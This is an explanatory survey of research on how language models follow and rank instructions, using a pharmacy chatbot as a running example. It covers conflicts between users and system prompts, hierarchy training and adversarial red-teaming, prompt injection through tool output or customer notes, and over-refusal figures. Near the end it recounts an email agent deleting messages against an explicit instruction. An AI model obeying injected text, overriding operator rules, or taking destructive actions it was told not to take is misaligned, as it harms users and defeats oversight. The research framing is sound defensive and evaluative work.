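Bans on particular words or characters were fairly robust, and an experiment by Mittal (2026), described in Kutomanov's review of the field, gives some support for this. Models had to keep to a format while solving arithmetic problems or retelling a long text. The extra work hardly affected compliance with bans, but compliance with requirements about the end of the answer fell by as much as 50%.

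The pharmacy's rule 6 is also a prohibition, but it bans a meaning rather than particular words. A reply can state a dose without any digits, for example "half a spoonful", so results about banned words apply only partly. The 120-word limit should be easier to meet than the word counts in Vasileva's test because it is a maximum, so a model can aim below it.

Checking by program also has weaknesses. Of the replies that passed the test for code blocks, 82% met the constraint with empty blocks. About 27% of the sampled failures on the ordering puzzle had the right order, but in a layout the program couldn't read. Vasileva fixed several similar errors before the final analysis, but not this one.

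### Do failures happen independently?

Vasileva concludes that constraints fail almost independently. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the correlation coefficient $\varphi$ averaged 0.067, where 0 means that two constraints fail independently and 1 means that they always fail together. In the few strongly linked pairs, with values around 0.5, both constraints depended on the same feature of the text. For example, writing the wrong number of sentences breaks a rule about sentence count and also spoils an acrostic.

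If failures were independent and every constraint had the average success rate of 41%, the models would satisfy all eight constraints in $0.41^8$, or about 0.08%, of replies. The actual figure of 5.7% is roughly 70 times as high.

Much of this discrepancy comes from averaging over very different cases. Suppose one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets 2%. The first satisfies all eight constraints 17% of the time and the second almost never does, so they average about 8%. Raising their average rate of 41% to the eighth power would instead give less than 0.1%. For Vasileva's 15 models, raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%.

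Prompts also differ in difficulty. Some combine eight easy constraints, while others include an exact character count, which models almost never got right. Multiplying the average rate therefore underestimates how often even a single model satisfies every constraint. Claude Opus 4.7 met 80.2% of the constraints in prompts with five. Multiplication predicts that it would satisfy all five in 33% of replies, but it did so in at least half.

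Some failures also came in groups because of how the test worked. Models had to put their final answer between tags, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only 47% of its replies. Without the tags, the program checked the whole reply, including any reasoning, so the reply often failed many constraints at once.

A correlation of 0.067 between constraints still matters when there are eight of them. In a simple model where each reply's success rate is drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 41%, that correlation raises the chance of satisfying all eight from 0.08% to about 0.5%.

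Vasileva's data suggest that few specific pairs of rules interfere with each other, so a developer would gain little by searching for a compatible combination. But the developer still has to measure how often the model follows all the rules at once, because the average rate for single rules doesn't determine this, even if that average comes from prompts with the same number of rules.

### Plans, corrections and retries

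If a model can't satisfy all the rules in one attempt, the developer could ask it to plan, let it revise its reply, or have it try several times. Vasileva tested each method on three models.

Telling models to plan first didn't help. Vasileva compared a prompt with this instruction to an ordinary prompt with the same output allowance. At eight constraints, the fitted per-constraint rate was 64% with both, and GPT-5.5's threshold fell from eight constraints to seven with the planning prompt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a plan every time, so they didn't ignore the instruction. Perhaps strong models already plan as much as is useful.

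To test self-correction, Vasileva gave each model its own reply and asked it to check and revise it. The all-constraints rate rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, whose threshold moved from seven to eight. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't improve.

Retries helped more. The model wrote five replies to each prompt and passed if at least one met every constraint, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's threshold from three constraints to five. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts should include a success 83% of the time, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were only 22 to 24 points. The replies were nearly always worded differently, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 had repeated its mistakes on the spacecraft law in ten further attempts. Retries also require a way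 to recognise a good reply. Software can check JSON and word counts, but it can't check for a hidden dose so easily.

Some models performed much better with a higher limit on output tokens. Reasoning counts toward this limit, which was 4,096 for most models in the main test. Raising the limit alone increased DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three to five. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384, and the main comparison includes only the 16,384-token result. The thresholds reported for the other reasoning models may therefore be too low, and the ranking partly reflects how many tokens each model spends on reasoning.

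Repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt may be an easier remedy. According to Kutomanov's summary of Mittal's experiment, this often restored compliance to 90–100%. The pharmacy's program could restate the most important rules after the father's message.

### Five hundred keywords

Models do much better on a different kind of test. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words, such as "customer" and "revenue". Their benchmark, IFScale, counts each word as one instruction. When given all 500 words, the best model included 68%.

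Kutomanov's review describes three patterns of decline in these results. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o fell steeply from the start. With 150 to 200 words, models also missed words in the last third of the list noticeably more often than words in the first third. Vasileva randomised the order of constraints and found that position had almost no effect with up to 12, so the order of the pharmacy's eight rules probably matters little.

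The IFScale scores are now badly out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a blog post from a company that sells software for testing AI agents, repeats the experiment with models from 2026. Several included all 500 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to miss words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000. The post isn't peer-reviewed, and Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5. But the team first repeated the original experiment with three of the older models and got similar curves, which makes the improvement more credible.

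A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses about 50, so the share of reports that meet every constraint would be close to zero. At 500 words, however, a perfect score means that every constraint was met at once. Yet the same GPT-5.5 failed more than half of Vasileva's prompts with seven constraints. The number of constraints a model can satisfy clearly depends on what they are. Once a report contains the word "customer", later sentences can't change that, and including "customer" doesn't make it much harder to include "revenue". But if the report must have a certain number of sentences, each new sentence can break that requirement.

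Lists that mix several kinds of rules are harder for models to follow than lists of keywords. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules on required and forbidden words, word-count ranges, numbers of paragraphs, and exact openings and endings. With 80 rules, none of the models produced a perfect reply in about 160 attempts each. But a model can follow most of the rules and still rarely produce a perfect reply, since one that met each of 80 rules 95% of the time would succeed in only about one attempt in 60.

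Eliav also varied the format of the list and its place in the prompt. The models did about equally badly with Markdown, plain text, prose and tables. Putting 160 rules in the system prompt instead of the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth, so the system prompt has no general advantage for long lists of rules.

### Rules from real prompts

The benchmark includes rules that deployed chatbots don't have to follow, such as avoiding the letter "e", and leaves out anything a program can't check, such as tone or accuracy. Vasileva acknowledges that deployed systems typically combine two to six broad requirements. Results on realistic prompts are therefore a better guide to how models follow instructions in deployment, although they are harder to grade.

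*AGENTIF* combines the system prompts of 50 agents, such as the coding assistant Cursor, with user requests that GPT-4o drafted and human annotators rewrote. The resulting instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The best model on individual constraints, o1-mini, met 59.8% of them, but it met every constraint in just 26.9% of instructions. The highest rate for meeting every constraint was 27.2%, by QwQ-32B. GPT-4o met 58.5% of the individual constraints, compared with 87.0% on IFEval, where prompts are short and have one or two constraints on average.

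These failures were far from independent. If they had been, the observed figure for o1-mini would have been about 59.8% to the 12th power, or 0.2%, but it was more than 100 times higher. Part of the reason may be that the number of constraints varies between prompts, and conditions that don't apply to a request don't count. But the models probably also handled some requests well and failed others in several ways at once. An average over all the pharmacy's customers could hide the same pattern. Most questions about opening hours may get perfect replies, while messages like the father's, where nearly every rule applies, may usually get replies that break at least one rule.

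How developers express a rule also seems to matter. In *AGENTIF*, o1-mini met 80.8% of constraints conveyed through examples and 59.8% of those stated plainly. The two groups contain different constraints, so this isn't a direct comparison of wordings, but the gap makes a sample JSON reply worth trying alongside rule 2.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Kutomanov's review cites a newer benchmark, AdvancedIF, with 1,645 expert-written dialogues, including tests of system prompts. Each dialogue has up to 20 criteria, and GPT-5 with reasoning met all of them in 77.9% of cases. That is much higher than *AGENTIF*'s 27%, though the tasks differ and a model did the grading.

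Grading by a model can inflate the all-constraints rate considerably. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), by Harada and colleagues, tested models on up to ten instructions at once. Kutomanov reports that with ten instructions, the all-constraints rate was 65.7% when a model judged the responses and 21.3% when programs checked them. The judge needn't have been very lenient to cause this gap, since per-constraint rates of 96% and 86% would produce roughly these figures if failures were independent. The paper's results for single instructions agree with Vasileva's about which instructions are difficult. GPT-4o always included a title and avoided commas when asked, but it hit a specific character count only 62% of the time.

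Results for long documents also suggest that stronger models have trouble mainly when rules apply to the same piece of text. *LIFT* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 on documents in which each section had its own constraints. When the number of constraints per section stayed fixed, adding constraints elsewhere in the document affected the frontier models only mildly, while smaller models kept getting worse. The frontier models were less robust when all the constraints applied to the same text. The pharmacy's rules all apply to one short reply, so its prompt is closer to this harder case.

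Still, a strong current model would probably do much better on the pharmacy's prompt than GPT-5.5 did on Vasileva's puzzles. JSON, the customer's language and a maximum length are common requirements that rarely conflict. But a chatbot that follows all eight rules 95% of the time still breaks at least one rule for one customer in 20, and a casual test might easily miss that. To show with 95% confidence that the all-constraints rate is at least 99%, the pharmacy would need 299 test replies in a row with no broken rules. It would also need a separate set of that size for overdose messages, because results on ordinary questions are weak evidence of how the chatbot handles them.

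## When the user contradicts the system prompt

In most of the tests so far, nothing contradicted the model's rules, but customers sometimes ask for what the rules forbid. Suppose a mother asks the pharmacy's chatbot how much paracetamol to give her five-year-old, and wants the answer in plain text. Rule 2 requires JSON and rule 6 forbids giving the dose, so the chatbot can't satisfy both her and the pharmacy.

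### Inability and failure to rank

If the chatbot replies with a dose in plain text, it may be unable to follow the rules. For example, it might write broken JSON for everyone, or fail to recognise "half a spoonful" as a dose. Clearer wording or a stronger model may fix this. Alternatively, the chatbot may be able to follow the rules but give her request priority. Fixing that requires a model that ranks the pharmacy's instructions above hers.

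A developer can tell the two apart by testing the same rule with and without a conflict. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this on nine tasks in three settings. In the reference setting, a single user message contains all the instructions. In the aligned setting, the instructions are split across messages, such as a system prompt and a user message, and nothing contradicts the main instruction. In the conflict setting, a lower-ranked message asks for something incompatible with it. The last column below divides the conflict score by the reference score, which removes most of the effect of ability.

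| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict | Conflict ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 | 76% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 | 15% |

Llama 3.1 70B had the highest reference score of the four and the lowest conflict score, so its main problem was ranking the conflicting instructions. The same seems true of the 13 models as a group. In 87% of the failures on formatting rules, the model did what the user asked, and it followed neither instruction in only 3%.

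A second experiment, in *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026), used even simpler conflicts, such as "at least 10 sentences" in the system prompt and "less than 5 sentences" in the user's message. Six models followed single constraints 75% to 91% of the time, but they followed the system prompt's constraint only 10% to 46% of the time when the two conflicted. GPT-4o did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

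This probably overstates the failure. The system prompt in the basic version contained only the constraint, and a model could reasonably read "at least 10 sentences" as a default that the user may change. When the researchers added that the model must always follow the constraint, GPT-4o's compliance rate on the simplest prompts rose from 47% to 64%. That still leaves many failures that ambiguity can't explain. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

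### The instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy is the order of authority among messages when they conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full administrator privileges, and they ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as web search. OpenAI later added a developer level below the system level, and it reserves the system level for the company that provides the model. Under that scheme, the pharmacy's eight rules would be a developer message.

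Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact rule for resolving conflicts. Let $Y_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $G_i$ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting down from the highest. The replies still allowed after role $i$ are

$$Y_i = Y_{i-1} \cap G_i$$

unless no reply belongs to both sets. In that case, $Y_i = Y_{i-1}$.

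Each role can narrow the replies that the roles above it allow, but an instruction that would leave no possible reply has no effect. The pharmacy's rules allow only replies that are in JSON and don't include a dose. None of these is in plain text, so the mother's request for plain text has no effect. If she had asked for short sentences instead, some replies would satisfy both her and the pharmacy, and the chatbot should write one of them.

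$G_i$ covers everything a role asks for, so the formula, taken literally, would discard the user's acceptable request for short sentences because her request for plain text is unacceptable. A model therefore has to split her message into separate requests and apply the rule to each.

The formula also doesn't specify how to handle an excluded request. Wallace and colleagues want the model to ignore such a request if it can, and to refuse only if it can't proceed otherwise. So the chatbot should simply answer in JSON. It has to decline to give the dose, but it could refer the mother to a pharmacist.

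### Training a model to rank instructions

In the RNR experiment described earlier, every training reply satisfied both the system prompt and the user, so the model had no conflicts to learn from. Training for the hierarchy supplies them, usually in three steps:

1. Build conflicts. Researchers write or generate system prompts with rules, then add messages of lower rank that ask the model to break them.
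2. Reward obedience to the higher authority. The training makes replies that keep the rule more likely and replies that break it less likely.
3. Include harmless cases. Some messages ask for things that the rules allow, and here the model must comply. Without them, it could do well in training by refusing everything.

When instructions conflicted, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For instructions that did not conflict, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model had to write the same poem as it would for the whole request.

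For narrow tasks such as translation, they used context distillation. They generated replies with an extra system message that told the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the replies in which the model obeyed those instructions anyway, then trained it on the rest without the extra message.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version fine-tuned the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that they had deliberately left out of training, so the model had learned something more general than how to resist the attacks it was trained on. But it refused too often on two tests of harmless messages, one of which used requests that looked like attacks.

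### Data from deployed prompts

OpenAI did not release this data. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu and colleagues built an open alternative from 1,850 of the real chatbot prompts they had collected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the guardrails in each prompt, then wrote roughly five user messages that conflicted with them and five that didn't. For the duck in Baltimore's harbour, the user asks for its name in a harmless message and commands it to speak English in a conflicting one. GPT-4o answered all 18,497 messages.

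The researchers combined these answers with other public data for supervised fine-tuning. They also ran DPO on pairs of replies. In the pairs built from the chatbot prompts, the preferred reply came from GPT-4o and the rejected reply was the worst of three from a weaker model.

The table gives pass rates on five tests. The first uses handwritten messages to realistic chatbots. The second fills the conversation with examples of unrelated tasks. The third has users try to get around the rules of games and security systems. In the fourth, the model guards an access code. The fifth puts format rules in the system prompt without any conflict. All but the last two rows are versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

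| Model or method | Realistic chatbots | Distractions | Games and security | Access code | Format rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.3% | 61.9% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 66.2% |
| Classifier-free guidance | 57.7% | 78.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 77.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.6% | 29.2% | 78.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| DPO | 72.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% | 46.9% | 77.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 66.9% | 81.0% | 83.2% | 78.5% | 83.8% |
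| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% | 91.7% | 85.6% | 78.1% |
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% | 93.5% | 84.7% | 93.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone halved the model's score on distractions, and DPO alone made it worse at guarding the access code. Together they raised all five scores by 18 to 28 points and put this small model ahead of GPT-4o mini on every test. The gain on format rules, which involve no conflicting instructions, means that the training also improved the model's ability.

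Classifier-free guidance changes how the program picks tokens and leaves the weights alone. The program computes the next-token probabilities twice, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{P}(y_t) \propto P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \left( \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t})}{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)^{\gamma}$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary model, and a larger $\gamma$ gives the prompt more influence. Suppose the reply to the mother can start only with a curly bracket or a word, and the bracket's probability is 60% with the system prompt and 5% without it. Setting $\gamma = 1.5$ raises that probability to 89%. Guidance can only amplify an effect the prompt already has, and Mu and colleagues suspect that it strengthens a mechanism that training has already put in the model. Guidance added little to the version that had gone through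 both kinds of training, except on games and security.

Reasoning models gave uneven results. o3-mini did far better than GPT-4o on the realistic-chatbot and distraction tests, but about the same on the two adversarial tests, in which users try to defeat the rules. Mu and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models more with finding the relevant rule than with resolving conflicts, but GPT-4o's scores on the adversarial tests were already high, which left less room to improve. DeepSeek's R1 beat V3, which shares its base model but lacks reasoning training, by 21 points on distractions and 7 to 10 points on the two adversarial tests, but did no better on realistic chatbots.

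### Stating the hierarchy in the prompt

A developer who can't train the model might explain the hierarchy in the system prompt instead. Zhang and colleagues opened the prompt with a paragraph that ranked the four kinds of message and told the model to follow the highest-ranked message in any conflict. It made little difference. Llama 3.1 70B's average conflict score rose from 14.0 to 17.1, but GPT-4o got worse at carrying out the system's task (71.7 to 65.7) and at ignoring instructions in tool output (63.2 to 56.0). Wallace and colleagues had earlier found that training GPT-3.5 Turbo worked much better than giving it a similar paragraph, although combining the two sometimes worked best.

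This is probably because the paragraph is itself text in the system slot. If a model doesn't already prioritize that slot, there is no more reason to expect it to follow a sentence about ranking than to follow rule 2.

Tone influenced the models more than it should have. In one IHEval task, the system prompt asked for the verbs in a text and the user asked for a translation. Wording the user's request more strictly lowered the models' average score from 31.8 to 9.3, while stricter wording in the system prompt raised it only to 37.1. A customer who insists on plain text may therefore get it when one who asks politely would not.

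### IH-Challenge

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers published a much more demanding version of hierarchy training. Guo and colleagues wanted the model to fail in training only when it ranked instructions incorrectly, so they chose rules that are easy to follow, such as "include the word 'kiwi'" or "output valid JSON". A short program can check each rule whatever the user writes, so there is no need for a second model as a judge, which the trained model might learn to fool.

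Each training task consists of a message with a rule, a checking program and a blank for the conflicting message. An attacker model fills in the blank during training. It tries a message on the current version of the model, sees whether the reply passed, and revises the message until it gives up or runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the passing replies more likely. As the model improves, the attacker has to find harder messages. Roughly, the training maximises

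$$\mathbb{E}_{s,x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid s, x)}\big[R_s(y)\big]$$

where $R_s(y)$ is 1 if the reply obeys the rule in $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward depends on the rule but not on the conflicting message, so no wording by the user can change which reply earns it.

The harmless cases look like violations but aren't. For example, the system prompt might give the model a password and label it as not confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. When the researchers left these cases out, average robustness rose slightly from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on tests of over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

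The method raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. In realistic conversations on sensitive subjects, with a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% and helpfulness stayed about the same. This is the most encouraging result for rules like the pharmacy's rule 6, because no program can check such policies and the model was trained on rules about words and formats, with nothing like these policies in the training.

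The training hardly changed scores in science and mathematics, but it lowered the share of ordinary chat replies that beat those of an older model, o1, from 71% to 66%, and it lowered a score for how well users like the style of the replies from 0.46 to 0.40. It also didn't improve how the model handles conflicts between system and developer messages, 86% of which it resolved correctly both before and after the training.

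Determined people could still get the model to break its rules. The researchers paid 127 testers, with a bounty for success, to keep revising their messages until the model violated a rule. The testers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against GPT-5-Mini and in 11.7% against the trained version. When a second copy of the model checked each reply, the figure was 7.1%. An attacker model also succeeded increasingly often as it trained against the finished model. Training falls far short of enforcing the rules if a persistent person can succeed about one time in nine, though the pharmacy's ordinary customers are much less of a threat than paid testers.

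Prompt-based defences also became less useful after training. Repeating the rules after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a slight loss of capability. On the trained model, such defences added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some even made the model less robust.

### How newer models rank instructions

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) tested 32 configurations of recent models for HiddenLayer, an AI security company. When the user contradicted the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. They succeeded 96.6% of the time when there was no conflict, so most of the failures were again failures to rank the instructions correctly. The best model in the main comparison, GPT-5.4, reached 98.3%, and one of the weakest, Qwen 3 235B, reached 60.4%. Models were worse at ignoring instructions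 hidden in a tool's output, averaging 69.6%.

On average, models were best at following rules about permitted subjects and opinions (93.8%), which is encouraging for rule 5. They were less reliable at following rules about format (84.5%) and confidentiality (82.0%), which resemble rules 2 and 8. They did worst with a ban on using any tools, which they obeyed 53.2% of the time.

Better wording helped far more here than in IHEval. When the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule and closed some loopholes, average compliance with the same 99 rules rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. These models are newer, and many have probably had hierarchy training. The added text also strengthened a specific rule by making clear that the user may not change it, whereas IHEval's paragraph stated a general policy. The pharmacy could extend rule 2 in the same way by adding "even if the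 customer asks for another format".

Prescribing the exact refusal as well brought the average back down to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. But the test then failed any reply that didn't give the prescribed refusal, even if it kept the original rule, so the models didn't necessarily break the original rules more often.

### Steering without training

Researchers can also change the ranking inside the model while it runs. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, do this with a method called V-Steer. An attention head averages value vectors $v_j$ with attention weights $\alpha_j$, and V-Steer multiplies each vector by a factor $m_j$:

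$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j\, m_j\, v_j$$

The method first estimates how much each instruction contributes, through each attention head, to the first token of the reply. It then edits only the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's. In those heads, the factor is above 1 for tokens in the system's instruction, below 1 for tokens in the conflicting user instruction, and 1 for all other tokens. The edit happens once, before the model starts writing, so the reply takes hardly any longer to generate.

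Steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5% on the basic version of the conflicts from *Control Illusion*, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 4.9% to 92.0% on another version. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the prompt achieved only 10.8% and 31.7% on the same simple prompts. Steering involved no further training, so the models must already have been able to follow the system's constraint, which confirms that they had failed to rank it above the user's.

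However, the method does not determine which instruction has authority, so whoever applies it must specify which words conflict and which side should win. Zeng and colleagues showed this by putting both constraints in the user's message, attributing one to a CEO and the other to an intern, and steering the model towards the intern's. Llama-3.1-8B then followed the CEO's constraint 14.9% of the time, down from 42.1%. To use the method, the pharmacy would need access to the model's internals and a reliable way to find the conflicting words in each customer's message, which may be harder.

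### Conflicts between whole tasks

The training data may have had a gap. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026), Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues distinguish goals, which specify what to do, from constraints, which restrict how to do it. The mother's request for plain text sets one constraint against another, while her request for a dose sets a goal against a constraint. Chen and colleagues found no conflicts between two goals in the existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA.

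They created 9,544 such conflicts from pairs of text-editing instructions. In one, the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The right reply puts the user's message inside the tags without following it. A program computes both the right and the wrong reply, and DPO trains the model to prefer the right one.

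The training carried over to realistic tasks, even though almost nobody would send a chatbot such a message. Chen and colleagues measured performance under conflict as a share of performance without it, as in the last column of the first table above. The average share rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. Adding the new conflicts to part of NVIDIA's data also worked better than using that data alone, by 18.0 and 10.5 points respectively. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points.

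In a few cases the share exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. The researchers treat this as a sign of excessive caution and recommend adding harmless examples, which their data lacked. They also didn't test the models against attackers who adapt to them, so the gains may not hold against people like OpenAI's paid testers.

Other work adds levels to the hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five and requires the model to prefer the right reply by a wider margin when the conflicting instructions come from levels further apart.

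### Training weights so that prompts work better

Hierarchy training is a third option besides writing a prompt and training a fixed behaviour into the weights. A pharmacy that fine-tuned a model never to give children's doses would put rule 6 into $\theta$ and would have to retrain the model to change the rule. In hierarchy training, as in the RNR experiment, the system prompt $s$ varies, so the model must take the rule from $s$, and it must also follow that rule when $x$ contradicts it. The rule stays in the prompt, where the pharmacy can edit it in a minute.

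If the model's developer improves this training, the model will follow the same eight rules more reliably without any change in their wording. It will also follow a badly written rule more reliably, because the hierarchy ranks instructions by their source and not by whether they make sense.

The model identifies the source of a piece of text by its role markers. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), training that gives privileged roles more influence therefore makes correct labelling a security requirement. Suppose the pharmacy's program copied customers' delivery notes into the system prompt so that the chatbot could answer questions about orders. A customer could then put an instruction in the notes, and better hierarchy training would make the chatbot more likely to obey it.

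## Instructions in long conversations and agent tasks

Even a model that ranks the pharmacy's rules above a customer's wishes has to keep following those rules as the conversation grows. Most of the tests so far lasted one or two messages. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools, such as a mailbox or a command line, and read the results. It may work for hundreds of steps on instructions it received at the start.

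Over that time an instruction can fade, meaning it is still in the input but has less influence on the replies. It can also get lost when software summarises the conversation to save space, or the model can misapply it in a situation its writer didn't foresee.

### Attention decay

The usual explanation for fading is attention decay. An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so every new message competes with the system prompt for a share of them. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracks this share. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight that the latest token, at position $t$, gives to token $i$, and the system prompt has $|s|$ tokens, the prompt's share is

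$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

An attention head that spread its attention evenly over a text of $t$ tokens would give a prompt of $|s|$ tokens a share of $|s|/t$. For a 300-token prompt, that share is 50% when the text is 600 tokens long and 5% when it is 6,000.

In real attention heads, however, the share of attention stays level while the model writes a single reply, so the decline seems to come with new turns, when text from the other speaker arrives. The same work found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself, according to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). The work shows that drift and falling attention occur together, but the idea that one causes the other is still a hypothesis.

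### Which rules fade

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models a policy file with eight formatting rules and had them investigate a simulated server fault. Three of the rules required something, such as a fixed incident number in every reply, and the other five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules.

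Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this difference. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule at any conversation length.

This looks inconsistent with the earlier finding that bans on words are fairly robust. The likely reason is that the ban on bullet points requires models to change how they normally write incident reports, whereas they can easily copy the incident number from their earlier replies. Across the study, failures increased with the number of input tokens, while the number of turns made almost no difference.

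Models also drift out of assigned roles. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models played a cold or a sarcastic character for 100 turns. The cold character became warmer in all three, and the sarcastic one became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models. Both shifted towards each model's default way of talking. The pharmacy's rule 1 should be less prone to this drift, since a polite assistant is already close to that default.

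### Fading without forgetting

A model can break a rule that it can still restate. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget. Over six turns, a scripted user pressed for a more novel or more rigorous proposal. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model for the constraints, and it restated them almost perfectly.

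Even when models restated the instructions correctly, their final proposals often stretched or broke them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs with a correct restatement and a non-compliant proposal ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%, so the absolute rates aren't reliable. Opus classified most of these cases as stretches rather than outright violations. Human raters found a violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

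Pressure lowered adherence more than length did. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence was about a third of a point lower under pressure than in conversations of the same length in which the user only wrote "Continue". Attention decay alone doesn't predict this difference. Sycophancy, the trained tendency to please the user, explains it better, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may make drift worse.

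Tests on the newest models also provide evidence against a slow decay. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions, copied each one at several points, and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it likes best. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but choose Python after hours of coding. They scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled a standard assistant's, and compared the scores with those for replies given after meaningless filler of the same length.

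The shift appeared by the first checkpoint and did not grow afterwards. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 by an amount in between. The size of the shift depends heavily on the judge, and for Claude Sonnet 5, five judges disagreed even about its direction. The questions also measure tone more than obedience to a developer's rules. Ding and colleagues note that newer models often follow strict format rules almost perfectly.

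Instructions do lose influence as a conversation or agent task gets longer, but length is only part of the cause. The content of the context, the user's requests and the model's training also matter.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a much larger drop when they studied a related problem in 15 models. Average performance on six tasks was 39% lower when users started with an underspecified request and gave the details over several turns than when they stated it fully at the start. Models that went wrong did not recover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a loss of ability. Neither study tested standing rules, but a father who mentions his daughter's age only in his third message creates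 the same difficulty for rule 6, because the chatbot learns late that the rule applies.

### The deleted inbox

When a conversation approaches the limit of what a model can read, an agent's software usually replaces it with a shorter version, often a summary written by the model. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the model can no longer see that rule.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway. In her account, which Willison quotes, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary left out the instruction.

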